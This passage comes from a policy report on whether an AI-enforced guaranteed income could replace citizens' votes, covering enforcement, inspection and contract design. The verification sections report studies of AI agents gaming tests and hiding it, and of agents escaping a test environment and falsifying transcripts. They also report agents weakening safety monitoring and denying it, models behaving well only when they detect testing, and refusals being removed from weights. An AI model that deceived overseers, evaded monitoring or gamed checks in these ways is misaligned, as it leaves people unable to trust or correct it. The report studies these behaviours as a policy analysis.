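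A defender of the device could reply that the elite would surrender much less this way than under democracy. Borrowers who sign a mortgage give up control of some money but still run their own households. Similarly, an elite that shared a third of its income could still decide on war, religion, policing and who ran the country. If it cared about those things, it would find a fixed payment much easier to accept than an election.

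The mortgage comparison works only because a court can make the borrower pay. An AI system would have to enforce the agreement against the people who command the police, and it would need more power to do this more reliably. In the extreme case, it would have its own army, and an elite that created such a system would no longer be the highest authority in its own country.

The elite could have partial control, with the right to cancel the deal only after a long notice period. Citizens who expected the elite to give notice on the first day would treat this as a fixed-term deal, so in the worked example the notice period would have to last the same 21 periods at a tax of 50 percent. If a revolution would destroy half of output, six periods would be enough. An elite might prefer this to a permanent commitment, even though it would pay a higher tax. It would still have to be unable to shorten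 the notice period.

Another option is to allow changes only if both sides agree. They could then correct mistakes like the one in the DAO's code and adapt the payments to a changing economy. Citizens would need a way to give or refuse consent, and the obvious one is a vote, which is how Alaska protects the principal of its fund. An elite that accepted this rule to avoid democracy would still be giving citizens a limited democratic power.

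*AGI and Lock-in* also notes that a regime could be impossible to overthrow by revolt and still let its people change the system by voting. An AI that could force an elite to pay a tax could presumably also force it to hold elections and respect the results. Better enforcement would make either promise easier to believe, so it does not favour promises of money over promises of elections.

### Would a surrender limited to transfers last?

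If the elite gave up control of the transfers alone and kept everything else, it would have a strong motive to take that control back. In the worked example, the permanent tax of one-third costs the elite 15.6 percent of total income every year. Ending the tax would be worth about 1.56 times the economy's annual output to the elite today, so the elite could spend more than a year's output on breaking the device and still gain.

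An elite that makes every other law might not have to break the device, because it can honour the transfer and recover the money elsewhere. In the example, a new charge that took 18 percent of citizens' income, perhaps through rents, licences or water fees, would cancel their whole gain even if the device still paid in full.

The elite could also shorten the list of people entitled to payment. Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits, and its government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024. An automatic system that paid every citizen would stop paying anyone who lost citizenship, unless it also controlled who counted as a citizen.

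The agreement could forbid each of these moves. It could guarantee citizens an income after all taxes and fees, fix the register of citizens and limit the prices of necessities. But to enforce those terms, the system would have to monitor most of the economy and overrule the government on taxes, prices and citizenship. The surrender would then extend beyond transfers to much of what governments do. If the agreement left out these terms to keep the surrender narrow, the elite could take the money back through taxes, fees, prices or changes to the register.

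Some narrow surrenders of power do last. In 2004 Dubai set up separate commercial courts for its new financial district, with proceedings in English and judges from countries such as Britain. The ruler can still change the courts' powers by decree, but they have survived for more than 20 years without democracy. They help attract foreign investors, who could take their money elsewhere if he undermined the courts. A promise to share wealth with people whose labour was no longer needed would not have that protection, since the elite would lose little if those people left.

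The device would be safer if powerful people needed it for themselves. Suppose the same AI system enforced property rights and contracts within the elite. A leader who switched it off to stop the citizens' payments would also endanger his allies' fortunes, and they could act together against him, as the captains do in Myerson's strong court. This works only if the elite cannot remove the citizens' payments and keep the rest of the system, because everyone in the elite would gain from that change and have no reason to fight over it. The elite would therefore have to depend on a system it could not fully control, either because the citizens' claim was built in too deeply for anyone to separate or because the system had its own reason to refuse to remove it.

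## Could citizens check such a device and trust it?

Even a device that the elite could never break would fail to keep the peace if citizens thought it was fake. Before standing down, they would need to know whether the system matches its description, whether it will keep paying when its owner wants it to stop, and whether the owner can replace it with one that is easier to control. Each of these needs a separate check, because an elite could let inspectors examine every line of a flawless payment system and then run the country's money through a different one.

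### How sure would citizens have to be?

The worked example gives a rough answer. Suppose the device is either genuine, in which case it never fails, or a sham that pays once and then stops for good, by which time citizens can no longer revolt. If they put the chance that it is genuine at p, they stay peaceful if

G(τ)[1 + pβ/(1 − β)] ≥ (θ − μ)/(1 − β)

The less sure they are, the higher the tax they need to make the gamble worthwhile.

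| Citizens' confidence that the device is genuine | Tax needed if a revolution would destroy 45% of output | Tax needed if it would destroy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| 95% | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 42.4% | 14.2% |
| 80% | no tax is enough | 16.2% |
| 50% | no tax is enough | 28.1% |

Citizens have to be at least 88 percent sure if the revolt cost is 45 percent, but only 38 percent sure if it is 50 percent, because they then have less to gain from a revolt.

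An elite that means to keep its word loses money when citizens doubt it. If citizens are 90 percent sure instead of certain, the higher tax costs the elite an extra 4.4 percent of total income in every period. The elite should therefore want strict inspectors, much as Myerson's leader wants a court that can remove him.

The inspectors would have to be very good. If citizens initially think the device is as likely to be a sham as genuine, and the inspection always passes a genuine device, it would have to catch 86 percent of shams for a pass to make them 88 percent sure the device is genuine. If there were a one-in-five chance that the elite had bribed or frightened the inspector into approving anything, a pass would leave citizens only 83 percent sure, even if the test itself were flawless. Approval from a second inspector, equally corruptible but independent of the first, would raise that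 to 96 percent. Citizens should therefore prefer several inspectors paid by different sources to one with an excellent reputation.

### Who would inspect on the citizens' behalf?

Rival states can inspect each other because each can withhold something if the other refuses access. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, Russia. Either country could have expelled the other's inspectors if its own had been shut out. States can also use satellites, spies and technical staff to check on each other.

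Even states would find AI hard to inspect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that rivals would struggle to confirm that American systems lacked a dangerous ability or tendency, especially if American developers kept their methods secret.

Dispersed citizens are much worse placed to check such a device. No single person gains enough from an inspection to pay for one, and few could understand the results. Once the crowd has gone home, citizens also have no access of their own to deny in return if they are refused an inspection. They would need agents to carry out inspections for them.

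A public institute is one candidate to check the device. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, and its *Technical primer* (2026) explains how to judge whether an AI system is doing what people intended. But the institute is part of the British government, and a similar body in a country without meaningful elections would report to the elite.

Independent researchers have more freedom but can see only what a company shows them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR also found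 that the agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI had agreed to this investigation, and an elite with something to hide would presumably give investigators less access.

Citizens could also turn to a foreign government or a rival AI company, but each has its own interests and could make a private deal with the elite. A trade union or an elected citizens' body might serve them better. It could choose and pay the inspectors, and organize protests again if the elite denied the inspectors access. But such a body would have de facto power, so an elite that wanted to stop paying citizens would have good reason to dissolve it first.

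### What a proof can settle

Ordinary software is the easiest part to check. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves in a stated way on every permitted input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 widely shared software libraries.

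The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are so long that somebody reading one line a second without stopping would need almost six years to finish.

Nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker, a small program that experts have verified, will reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. Citizens could therefore accept a proof that passes the checker, even if it came from the elite's own AI. A union, a newspaper and a foreign university could each run the checker on their own computers and compare results.

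People would still have to read the statement being proved, which may be narrower than it sounds. The Claude proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) concern crashes and similar errors at 239 particular entry points to the libraries. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of one type of computer.

For a payment program, the useful statement to prove would be that it sends everyone on the register an equal share of the reported profit exactly once a year. Trying to prove a similar statement about The DAO would have exposed the flaw that let an attacker drain it, if somebody had thought to specify that statement. But no proof about the code can show that the company reported its profit truthfully, that the register is complete, or that the verified program is the one actually running.

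### What nobody can yet prove about a model

An AI model that interprets an agreement is much harder to check. Its behavior comes from an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody has a mathematical definition of keeping an agreement in good faith.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team describes moving away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work, toward research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses some interpretability tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

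These tools are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model has bad aims, "but failure to do so tells us little." An elite's critics could use such a tool to expose a sham, but citizens deciding whether to go home need evidence that the device is genuine. If an inspection would catch only a fifth of shams, a pass would raise their confidence in the device from 50 percent to just 56.

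Inspectors can also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Lindsey worries that this will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops. Inspectors might therefore be able to check the system that citizens accepted, but not the one that replaces it ten years later.

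The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on something closer to what citizens would need. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using the structure of what a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without first observing a failure. Citizens could then compare that estimate with the highest failure rate they could tolerate. This is still a research plan, and several of the necessary methods do not exist.

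### How well do current models keep rules?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

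Whether the best of these figures is low enough depends on how often the system has a chance to fail. Citizens in the worked example can bear a failure risk of up to 1.4 percent a year, but a system with a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each monthly payment would have a 9 percent chance of cheating at least once in a given year.

The tests also tempt agents to take shortcuts so that they appear to have done what their user asked, whereas an enforcement system would have to resist its user. A model might score well because it is unusually faithful to its owner's wishes, which would make it bad at protecting other people's money. One scenario that Faisal describes is closer to the problem. An agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. It served its user at the expense of a third party, which is what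 citizens would have to fear.

With testing, though, developers could run an AI system through about 212 simulated years in a short time, instead of waiting that long for a promise to prove reliable enough. They could make the simulated elite beg, lie, threaten and forge new laws.

Those years would count as evidence only if the system could not tell them from real ones. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its existing alignment tests, the rate of bad behavior fell to zero. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers suppressed its internal sense that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. A payment system that could recognize an inspection might similarly behave well only while it was being inspected.

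Stricter instructions reduce cheating by AI models, but not enough to rely on. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit rules, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more often under stricter instructions, and some of the cheating shifted to methods that were harder to rule out. An agreement that listed every forbidden way to withhold a payment could have the same weakness.

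Asking the system whether it has kept the rules is not much use either. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on tasks where they could cheat. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A case that OpenAI described in October 2026 is more worrying for a device that has to watch its owner. In two recent incidents, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, though nobody had ordered them to, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. If an elite's agents disabled the citizens' device in the same way, the elite could truthfully say it had not ordered them to, and then be slow to repair the damage.

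Using many agents to check one another may not solve the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

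This undermines the idea of protecting an agreement by having several copies of an AI system vote. The earlier example of five copies, each with a 1 percent chance of going wrong, assumed that their failures were independent. Suppose instead that the copies can see one another's conduct, and that once one goes wrong, each of the others has a 44 percent chance of copying it. The majority would then be wrong about 3 percent of the time, more often than a single copy. The figure is only illustrative, because Vaid's agents were not enforcing anything, but the risk of copying is a good reason to keep the copies from seeing one another's conduct.

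### Could the owner swap the system?

Even if inspectors somehow established that a model would never help its owner cheat, the owner could still get around it in several ways that Patell and Guest describe. An elite could use all of them against citizens.

The owner could alter the model. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, but they would need continuing access to the computers to confirm that the weights still matched it.

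The owner could also build a second model in secret. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for most of the country's large computing centers. States might manage that with satellites and records of chip sales. Citizens would find it harder, because they would have to show that no second model existed anywhere in a country that the elite controlled.

The approved model might also help design its successor, which might not follow the same principles. One answer is to build a model that refuses to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would be very hard to do and dangerous if it worked, because it would make mistakes in the original model difficult to correct and could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

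Citizens can see for themselves whether their money has arrived, but they can learn little from regular payments about a replacement the elite is holding in reserve.

### Twenty-six years of doubt about a few numbers

Suspicion can last a long time even among experts, as a case from encryption shows. Much of the encryption on the internet uses elliptic curves, which let two computers agree on a secret key. A US standard adopted in 2000 recommended particular curves. The National Security Agency had supplied a "seed" number for several of these curves, and a public formula turned each seed into a curve.

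Anyone could check that a curve was generated from its seed, but the agency did not explain where the seeds came from. It might have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 made this seem more plausible, because they pointed to a backdoor in another standard the agency had promoted.

An agency employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but searches for the phrase failed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found the real origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less likely. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

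The agency could have prevented most of this suspicion by choosing the seeds in public. A European group called Brainpool later did so for its own curves, using the digits of π and other well-known constants. An elite could likewise make the arbitrary choices in its device openly, before citizens agreed to the device. If it waited until later to explain those choices, the records and the people who remembered them might be gone.

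The case is also encouraging for the use of AI in inspections. People could check the answer themselves, so they did not have to trust Anthropic or its model. But this worked because the question had a definite answer that was easy to confirm, and there is no such answer to whether an elite will obey its own device in thirty years. Engineers could also keep using the curves while unsure about them, whereas citizens would have to decide whether to trust the device before their chance to revolt had passed.

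### How a strong party can make its word believable

If citizens cannot fully verify the device, the elite could try to reassure them in other ways. Patell and Guest sort such efforts by when the strong party gives something up and whether the loss depends on what it does later. They write about the United States and its rivals, and this report extends their argument to an elite and its citizens.

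An expense that the elite pays whatever it does later is a weak signal that it will keep its promise. An elite that planned to cheat would gain more from ending the revolt than one that meant to pay every year, so it would also be willing to give citizens a large sum on the day of the agreement. The same is true of expenses on a fixed schedule that the elite will pay in any case, such as maintaining the buildings where inspectors work.

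A public promise is different because the elite faces a penalty only if it breaks the promise, and that penalty comes from the audience. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States gained from it. When the promise is made to citizens, the audience is the injured party, which wants to punish the elite but may no longer have the means.

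Any of these signals could weaken if power shifts or if the people in charge or their aims change. A penalty that deters the elite today may look trivial after AI has made them far richer. A founder who sincerely wants to share may die, sell the company or come to enjoy being unaccountable, and citizens cannot inspect an heir's intentions.

Patell and Guest find a deposit more promising. The strong party hands valuable assets to an outsider and loses them if it breaks its word. In the worked example, a cheating elite gains about 1.56 times the economy's annual output, so the deposit would have to be worth at least that much, or about 39 percent of the value of all the income the elite would keep under the deal. If AI then made the economy ten times larger while the value of the deposit stayed the same, the deposit would cover only a tenth of the gain from cheating. Patell and Guest suggest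 increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artifacts.

The elite would also want to know when it would get its assets back, but if the agreement named a date, it could stop paying citizens the day after. Patell and Guest propose keeping AI chips permanently in a country that the depositor does not control and letting the depositor use them remotely. An elite that ran its economy on such chips would lose them if it stopped paying citizens. Unlike the World Bank in Chad, the host country would keep its leverage for as long as the elite needed the chips. But the host country could also falsely accuse the elite of a breach to keep the chips, or accept a bribe to overlook a real one, and a sufficiently powerful elite might take the chips back by force.

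The strongest option Patell and Guest consider is to make the harmful act impossible, for example with weapons that would fire only in response to an attack. This is closer to a promise not to repress people than a promise to pay them, and it might be more useful to citizens. If police robots could not act against a peaceful crowd, citizens would keep some of their ability to threaten the elite, which would make even the elite's ordinary promises easier to believe. Citizens would still have to verify the robots, with all the same difficulties, and make sure the elite had no other robots.

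Patell and Guest are more optimistic when the weaker side is unsure whether the stronger side will ever gain overwhelming power, or would abuse it. A promise then only has to shift the weaker side's beliefs somewhat, and several imperfect measures together may be enough. The same reasoning applies to citizens who still expect to have some leverage in the future, but not to those who are sure this is their last chance to use it.

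### What Americans say about sharing and trust

People may support a transfer of AI wealth without trusting anyone to carry it out. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,690 American adults. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) paraphrases the main question as whether to require AI firms to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. Support was 69 percent, and 64 percent when the pollster linked the idea to Senator Sanders.

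The same poll found much less confidence in the people who would have to keep the promise. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that 43 percent thought AI firms propose regulations to benefit themselves rather than protect the public. Only 30 percent said they trusted the US government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe, though 49 percent wanted the government rather than the companies to have the final say on safety standards. A single survey cannot show that trust has collapsed without an earlier one for comparison.

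Eighty-nine percent of respondents said companies should have to publish the results of all their internal safety tests. That would help experts more than ordinary citizens, and the companies would still design the tests.

These answers come from people who can vote out a government that mismanages the fund. Someone could want the public to own half of OpenAI and still refuse to give up their right to vote in exchange for a share of it.

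## Can a guaranteed income replace a vote?

If citizens could be certain that the elite would keep its promise to pay them forever, whether they should accept that income in place of the vote would depend on what they use the vote for besides getting money.

### The case for taking the money

If citizens care only about income, the case for replacing the vote with a guaranteed income is strong. In the worked example, the vote would bring them only about 2 percent more than a perfectly binding promise would, and an elite that handed over assets might offer them more than democracy would.

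A binding promise could also outlast any majority. Voters can elect a government that pays a generous income, then four years later elect one that cuts that income. Alaska's elected politicians stopped following the dividend formula in 2016. In 2025 the United States abruptly cut its foreign aid. The LessWrong post *Universal basic income in an AGI future* cites a projection that the cuts would cause about 600,000 deaths, two-thirds of them children.

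*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that free and fair elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that the most politically influential people often avoid their fair share of tax. If so, citizens who accepted a guaranteed income in place of a vote would be giving up a weak tool for a reliable payment.

The Gulf monarchies have kept a similar bargain for decades, giving their citizens generous benefits while hereditary rulers keep power. Saudi Arabia and Oman are both high-income countries, though *Position* describes most citizens of oil states like them as living in abject poverty.

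These examples support the device less than they seem to. The people who lost American aid could not vote in American elections. Saudi Arabia cut allowances for state employees in 2016 and restored them the next year amid public discontent. In 2020 it suspended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its value-added tax to 15 percent. A perfect device could have protected the allowances, but Saudi citizens would still have had no say over the tax.

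### Why an elite might want more voters

Some benefits of the vote are hard to replace with money. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that an elite may widen the vote even if nobody threatens it, because a larger electorate gives politicians a reason to provide public goods such as sewers.

When few people can vote, politicians can win by promising money or jobs to the voters most likely to switch sides. Sewers help everyone, so politicians cannot aim them at those voters. As the electorate grows, buying enough votes becomes too expensive, and promising sewers becomes a better way to win.

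Lizzeri and Persico illustrate this with a country where everyone has one unit of money and half the people can vote. A public good would cost all the money in the country and be worth three units to each person.

If only half the population can vote, a party that promises to build a public good worth three units to everyone can lose. Its rival can instead tax everyone and promise slightly more than three units each to just under a third of the population. Those people make up almost two-thirds of the voters, so the rival wins, and the remaining voters and everyone who cannot vote get nothing. If everyone could vote, a third of the population would be too few to win an election, so both parties would promise the public good and everyone would benefit.

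A guaranteed income could not give excluded people as much as the vote would, which is three units each. If a contract let each of them keep their one unit, they would have a third of that, and there would no longer be enough money to build the public good. Paying them three units each would take 50% more money than the country has.

Lizzeri and Persico's full model is less extreme. If politicians can offer only transfers, the whole elite opposes extending the vote because new voters would claim part of the money. But if the public good is valuable enough, a majority of the elite gains from extending the vote, while the swing voters whom politicians used to court lose.

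Nineteenth-century Britain fits this account in several ways. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 in the 1830s, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national output in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. An 1834 law gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each in elections for the boards that ran poor relief, and people who received relief lost their right to vote.

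But the 1832 reform mainly enfranchised the middle classes, so the fall in poor relief is weak evidence of what the poor would have done with the vote. Taxes became more progressive after 1870 and transfers grew after the 1890s, once many working men could vote. Lizzeri and Persico present their theory as a complement to the explanation based on the threat of revolution, and both could be true.

In their theory, the elite has its own reason to prefer the vote to a guaranteed income, but only while it faces the same dangers as its citizens. An elite that could protect itself privately from disease or dangerous AI would need public goods less, and so would have less reason to prefer the vote.

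### Rulers and prisons

A fixed payment arrives no matter who governs. A ruler could start a disastrous war and still pay every citizen on time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own, because they can remove that government. The paper also warns that governments can make voting less useful by restricting what citizens say, and that AI may help them do so.

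*Automation and political power*, another LessWrong post, asks what would protect people from repression once the state no longer needed them. An income alone would not, since a political prisoner could still receive every payment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats redistribution as a remedy for lost income, but looks to voting, representation and regulation for other kinds of disempowerment. Voters can oppress a minority, so people also need courts and legal rights. But when a small elite oppresses most of the population, the vote gives the victims a peaceful way to stop it.

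### A guaranteed income after a tenfold boom

A contract also has to define the income, and its drafters cannot know which definition will work. Suppose the elite promises each citizen $10,000 a year, about one-ninth of American output per person, and each citizen spends $4,000 on housing where land is scarce and $6,000 on other things.

AI then raises output per person tenfold, to $900,000. The other things halve in price because AI can make more of them. AI cannot make more land near jobs and family, so the same housing costs ten times as much. The old basket of housing and other things now costs $43,000.

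| What the contract guarantees | New payment | Share of output per person | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in money | $10,000 | 1.1% | Less than a quarter of the old basket |
| The old basket | $43,000 | 4.8% | The old basket, but nothing more |
| One-ninth of output per person | $100,000 | 11.1% | The same housing and 20 times as much of everything else |

A guaranteed income set as a fixed sum of money leaves citizens poorer in an economy that is ten times richer. If the guarantee instead covers a fixed basket of goods, they can live as before, but they may be unable to afford a new medicine or an AI system that everyone now needs to find work or deal with the government.

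A share of output does best here, but it would not if rich owners bid up the price of housing thirtyfold instead of tenfold. The same home would then cost $120,000, more than the whole payment. The basket would be the best of the three promises in that case, because the elite would have to pay for it at any price. Voters could also respond by building more homes, taxing land or changing the formula.

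In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka warn that a basic income set at a fixed sum of money would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. They suggest linking it to output or capital, but expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

It also matters which income is shared. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the scarce resource. The share of income going to physical capital rises toward 100 percent, while the share going to AI software eventually falls toward zero. A contract that promised citizens a fraction of AI software revenue could therefore look generous at first and end up paying almost nothing.

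### Four dollars a year since 1875

A promise of permanent income has already failed in this way. In 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lakes Huron and Superior ceded their land to the British Crown under the Robinson Treaties, in return for a promise of annual payments forever. Law360's *SCC's 9-0 judgment on interpreting historic treaties a big win* gives the first payments as $1.70 per person for the Huron group and $1.60 for the Superior group.

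Under the treaties, the payments were to rise if the land produced enough revenue, up to the equivalent of $4 per person, and the Crown could choose to pay more. According to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC orders Ontario and Canada to negotiate with First Nation*, the payment reached $4 in 1875 and has stayed there.

The recipients had little political power to change this. Until 1960, most First Nations people could vote in federal elections only if they gave up their legal status. From 1927 to 1951 it was also illegal to raise money for their legal claims without the government's permission.

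The Superior group sued in 2001 and the Huron group in 2014. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously that the Crown must consider from time to time whether it can increase the payments, and that courts can review its decisions. ABlawg (2024), a Canadian law blog, quotes Justice Jamal's conclusion that the Crown "has lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". Canada and Ontario had already agreed to pay the Huron group $10 billion for past losses.

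The case offers some hope for binding promises, since a court enforced one after 174 years. But enforcement depended on a court that could rule against the government. For most of that time, the Crown decided what its own promise required, and the people it owed could not vote the government out.

### Leaving some decisions for later

In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe explains why contracts leave gaps. Negotiating over every possibility takes time and money, people overlook some possibilities, and they cannot be sure how a court will interpret the contract. Advanced AI adds another problem, because people may not know what the possibilities are. O'Keefe compares this to rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has.

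AI could make detailed contracts cheaper to write. But AEI's *Will AI agents make the perfect contract?* notes that listing every contingency may be impossible for any computer, and that a contract is enforceable only if someone can prove a breach.

As a remedy, O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to accept certain decisions that someone will make later, with better information and within agreed limits. The table applies five legal tools from O'Keefe's report to a guaranteed income, which O'Keefe does not discuss.

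| Tool | How it works | Who would decide about the income |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One side can accept a fixed offer later | Each citizen, for example by switching from a fixed sum to a share of output |
| Impossibility | A court can release a party if events destroy a basic assumption of the deal | A judge |
| Broad standard | The contract sets a general duty, such as "best efforts" | Whoever interprets the duty |
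| Renegotiation | The parties must try to agree on new terms | The elite and someone representing the citizens |
| Third-party resolution | An expert, a board or an arbitrator settles disputes | Whoever the contract appoints, or a body it names to choose them |

Courts rarely release people from a contract just because it has become a bad deal. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a war closes the Suez Canal and forces a ship to sail 13,000 miles instead of 10,000, but the shipowner still has to deliver the cargo at the agreed price. This rule would help citizens if the elite complained that payments had become too expensive. But it would hurt them if their $10,000 no longer covered the rent, and even being released from the contract would not raise their income.

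A broad standard, such as "a decent standard of living", could adapt better, but the contract would need some way to measure it. An American court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had no objective way to judge those efforts.

Renegotiation is the most dangerous tool for citizens who can no longer revolt, because a party whose bargaining power has collapsed may not get terms as good as the original ones, O'Keefe warns. O'Keefe suggests making the stronger party pay a large sum if talks fail, but that would work only if someone could collect the money.

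That leaves the choice of a third party. O'Keefe advises against naming an expert in advance, since the person may die or become unsuitable before a dispute arises. The contract can instead name a body to choose one. If the elite controlled that body, the elite would decide what their own promise meant, as the Crown long did. An independent board that chose its own successors might resist the elite's control for a while, but citizens could not replace the board if it failed them.

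Citizens could choose the arbitrator by election or by drawing lots for a panel. An election would give them a vote, but only on who interprets the contract. A lottery would avoid campaigns, but citizens would need to make sure the elite did not rig the draw. An option is the only one of the five tools that citizens could use without a judge or a representative, since each person can choose separately. It would protect them only if the drafters had included a good choice.

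### Dependent on the owners, or free of them?

Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not from his benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could break the link between self-interest and providing for others. If 10,000 people owned all the AI systems and robots, they could trade with one another and ignore everyone else. A basic income paid by the owners would then depend on their goodwill.

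The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that governments collect taxes by threatening force, so citizens need not rely on the kindness of companies. In a democracy, citizens also keep formal power over the government. The owners depend on the state too, since most of their wealth consists of legal titles that they expect it to uphold.

Christiano's argument is a good defense of an income paid by a democracy, but without the vote, citizens would lose the formal power it relies on, while the owners might keep theirs. Epoch AI likewise notes that people who receive a basic income have only limited control over the capital that funds it, through their right to vote for those who tax and regulate that capital.

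Supporters of basic income see it as a source of independence. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), from the international basic income network BIEN, argues that a secure income gives people bargaining power against employers and landlords, and lets them leave abusive relationships. Voting often does little to help with such everyday problems.

A perfectly binding promise to share income would free citizens from relying on the goodwill of whoever paid them, but they would still depend on the elite's goodwill for their safety and other rights. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. On this view, someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could choose to stop being kind.

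People might also have money but little ability to do anything important with it. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* warns that a few companies could control the AI systems people need to start projects and solve problems. It suggests everyone may need guaranteed access to AI as well as an income.

The vote does not guarantee independence either. In the Transformer article *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell writes that taxes on employment provided about 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024. Dorrell warns that if AI companies replaced workers as the main source of revenue, even elected governments might become more responsive to a narrow group of corporate interests.

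### May one generation bind the next?

A permanent deal would bind people who never agreed to it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated that laws and public debts should expire after about 19 years, when most of the adults who had approved them would be dead. Madison replied that later generations could fairly owe something for improvements they inherited, and that laws that kept expiring would create damaging uncertainty.

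Madison's argument supports requiring the elite's heirs to keep paying, since they would inherit AI fortunes with a duty attached, much as someone might inherit a house with a mortgage. The argument gives weaker support for denying the vote to citizens' children. They would get the income, but their parents would have given away the children's say over wars, policing and who governs them.

In the worked example, even the highest useful tax would have to last at least 21 periods to prevent a revolt, so a deal that expired after Jefferson's 19 years would narrowly fail. The deal would have to bind some people who were too young to consent to it.

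Constitutions also bind later generations but usually let them make amendments. A contract with the government may be less permanent than it looks. An OpenAI official said that "applicable law" in the company's contract with the US Department of War meant the law in force when the contract was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that American courts would instead apply the law in force when an issue arose. If a guaranteed income were defined by "applicable law", a later government could cut it by changing the law.

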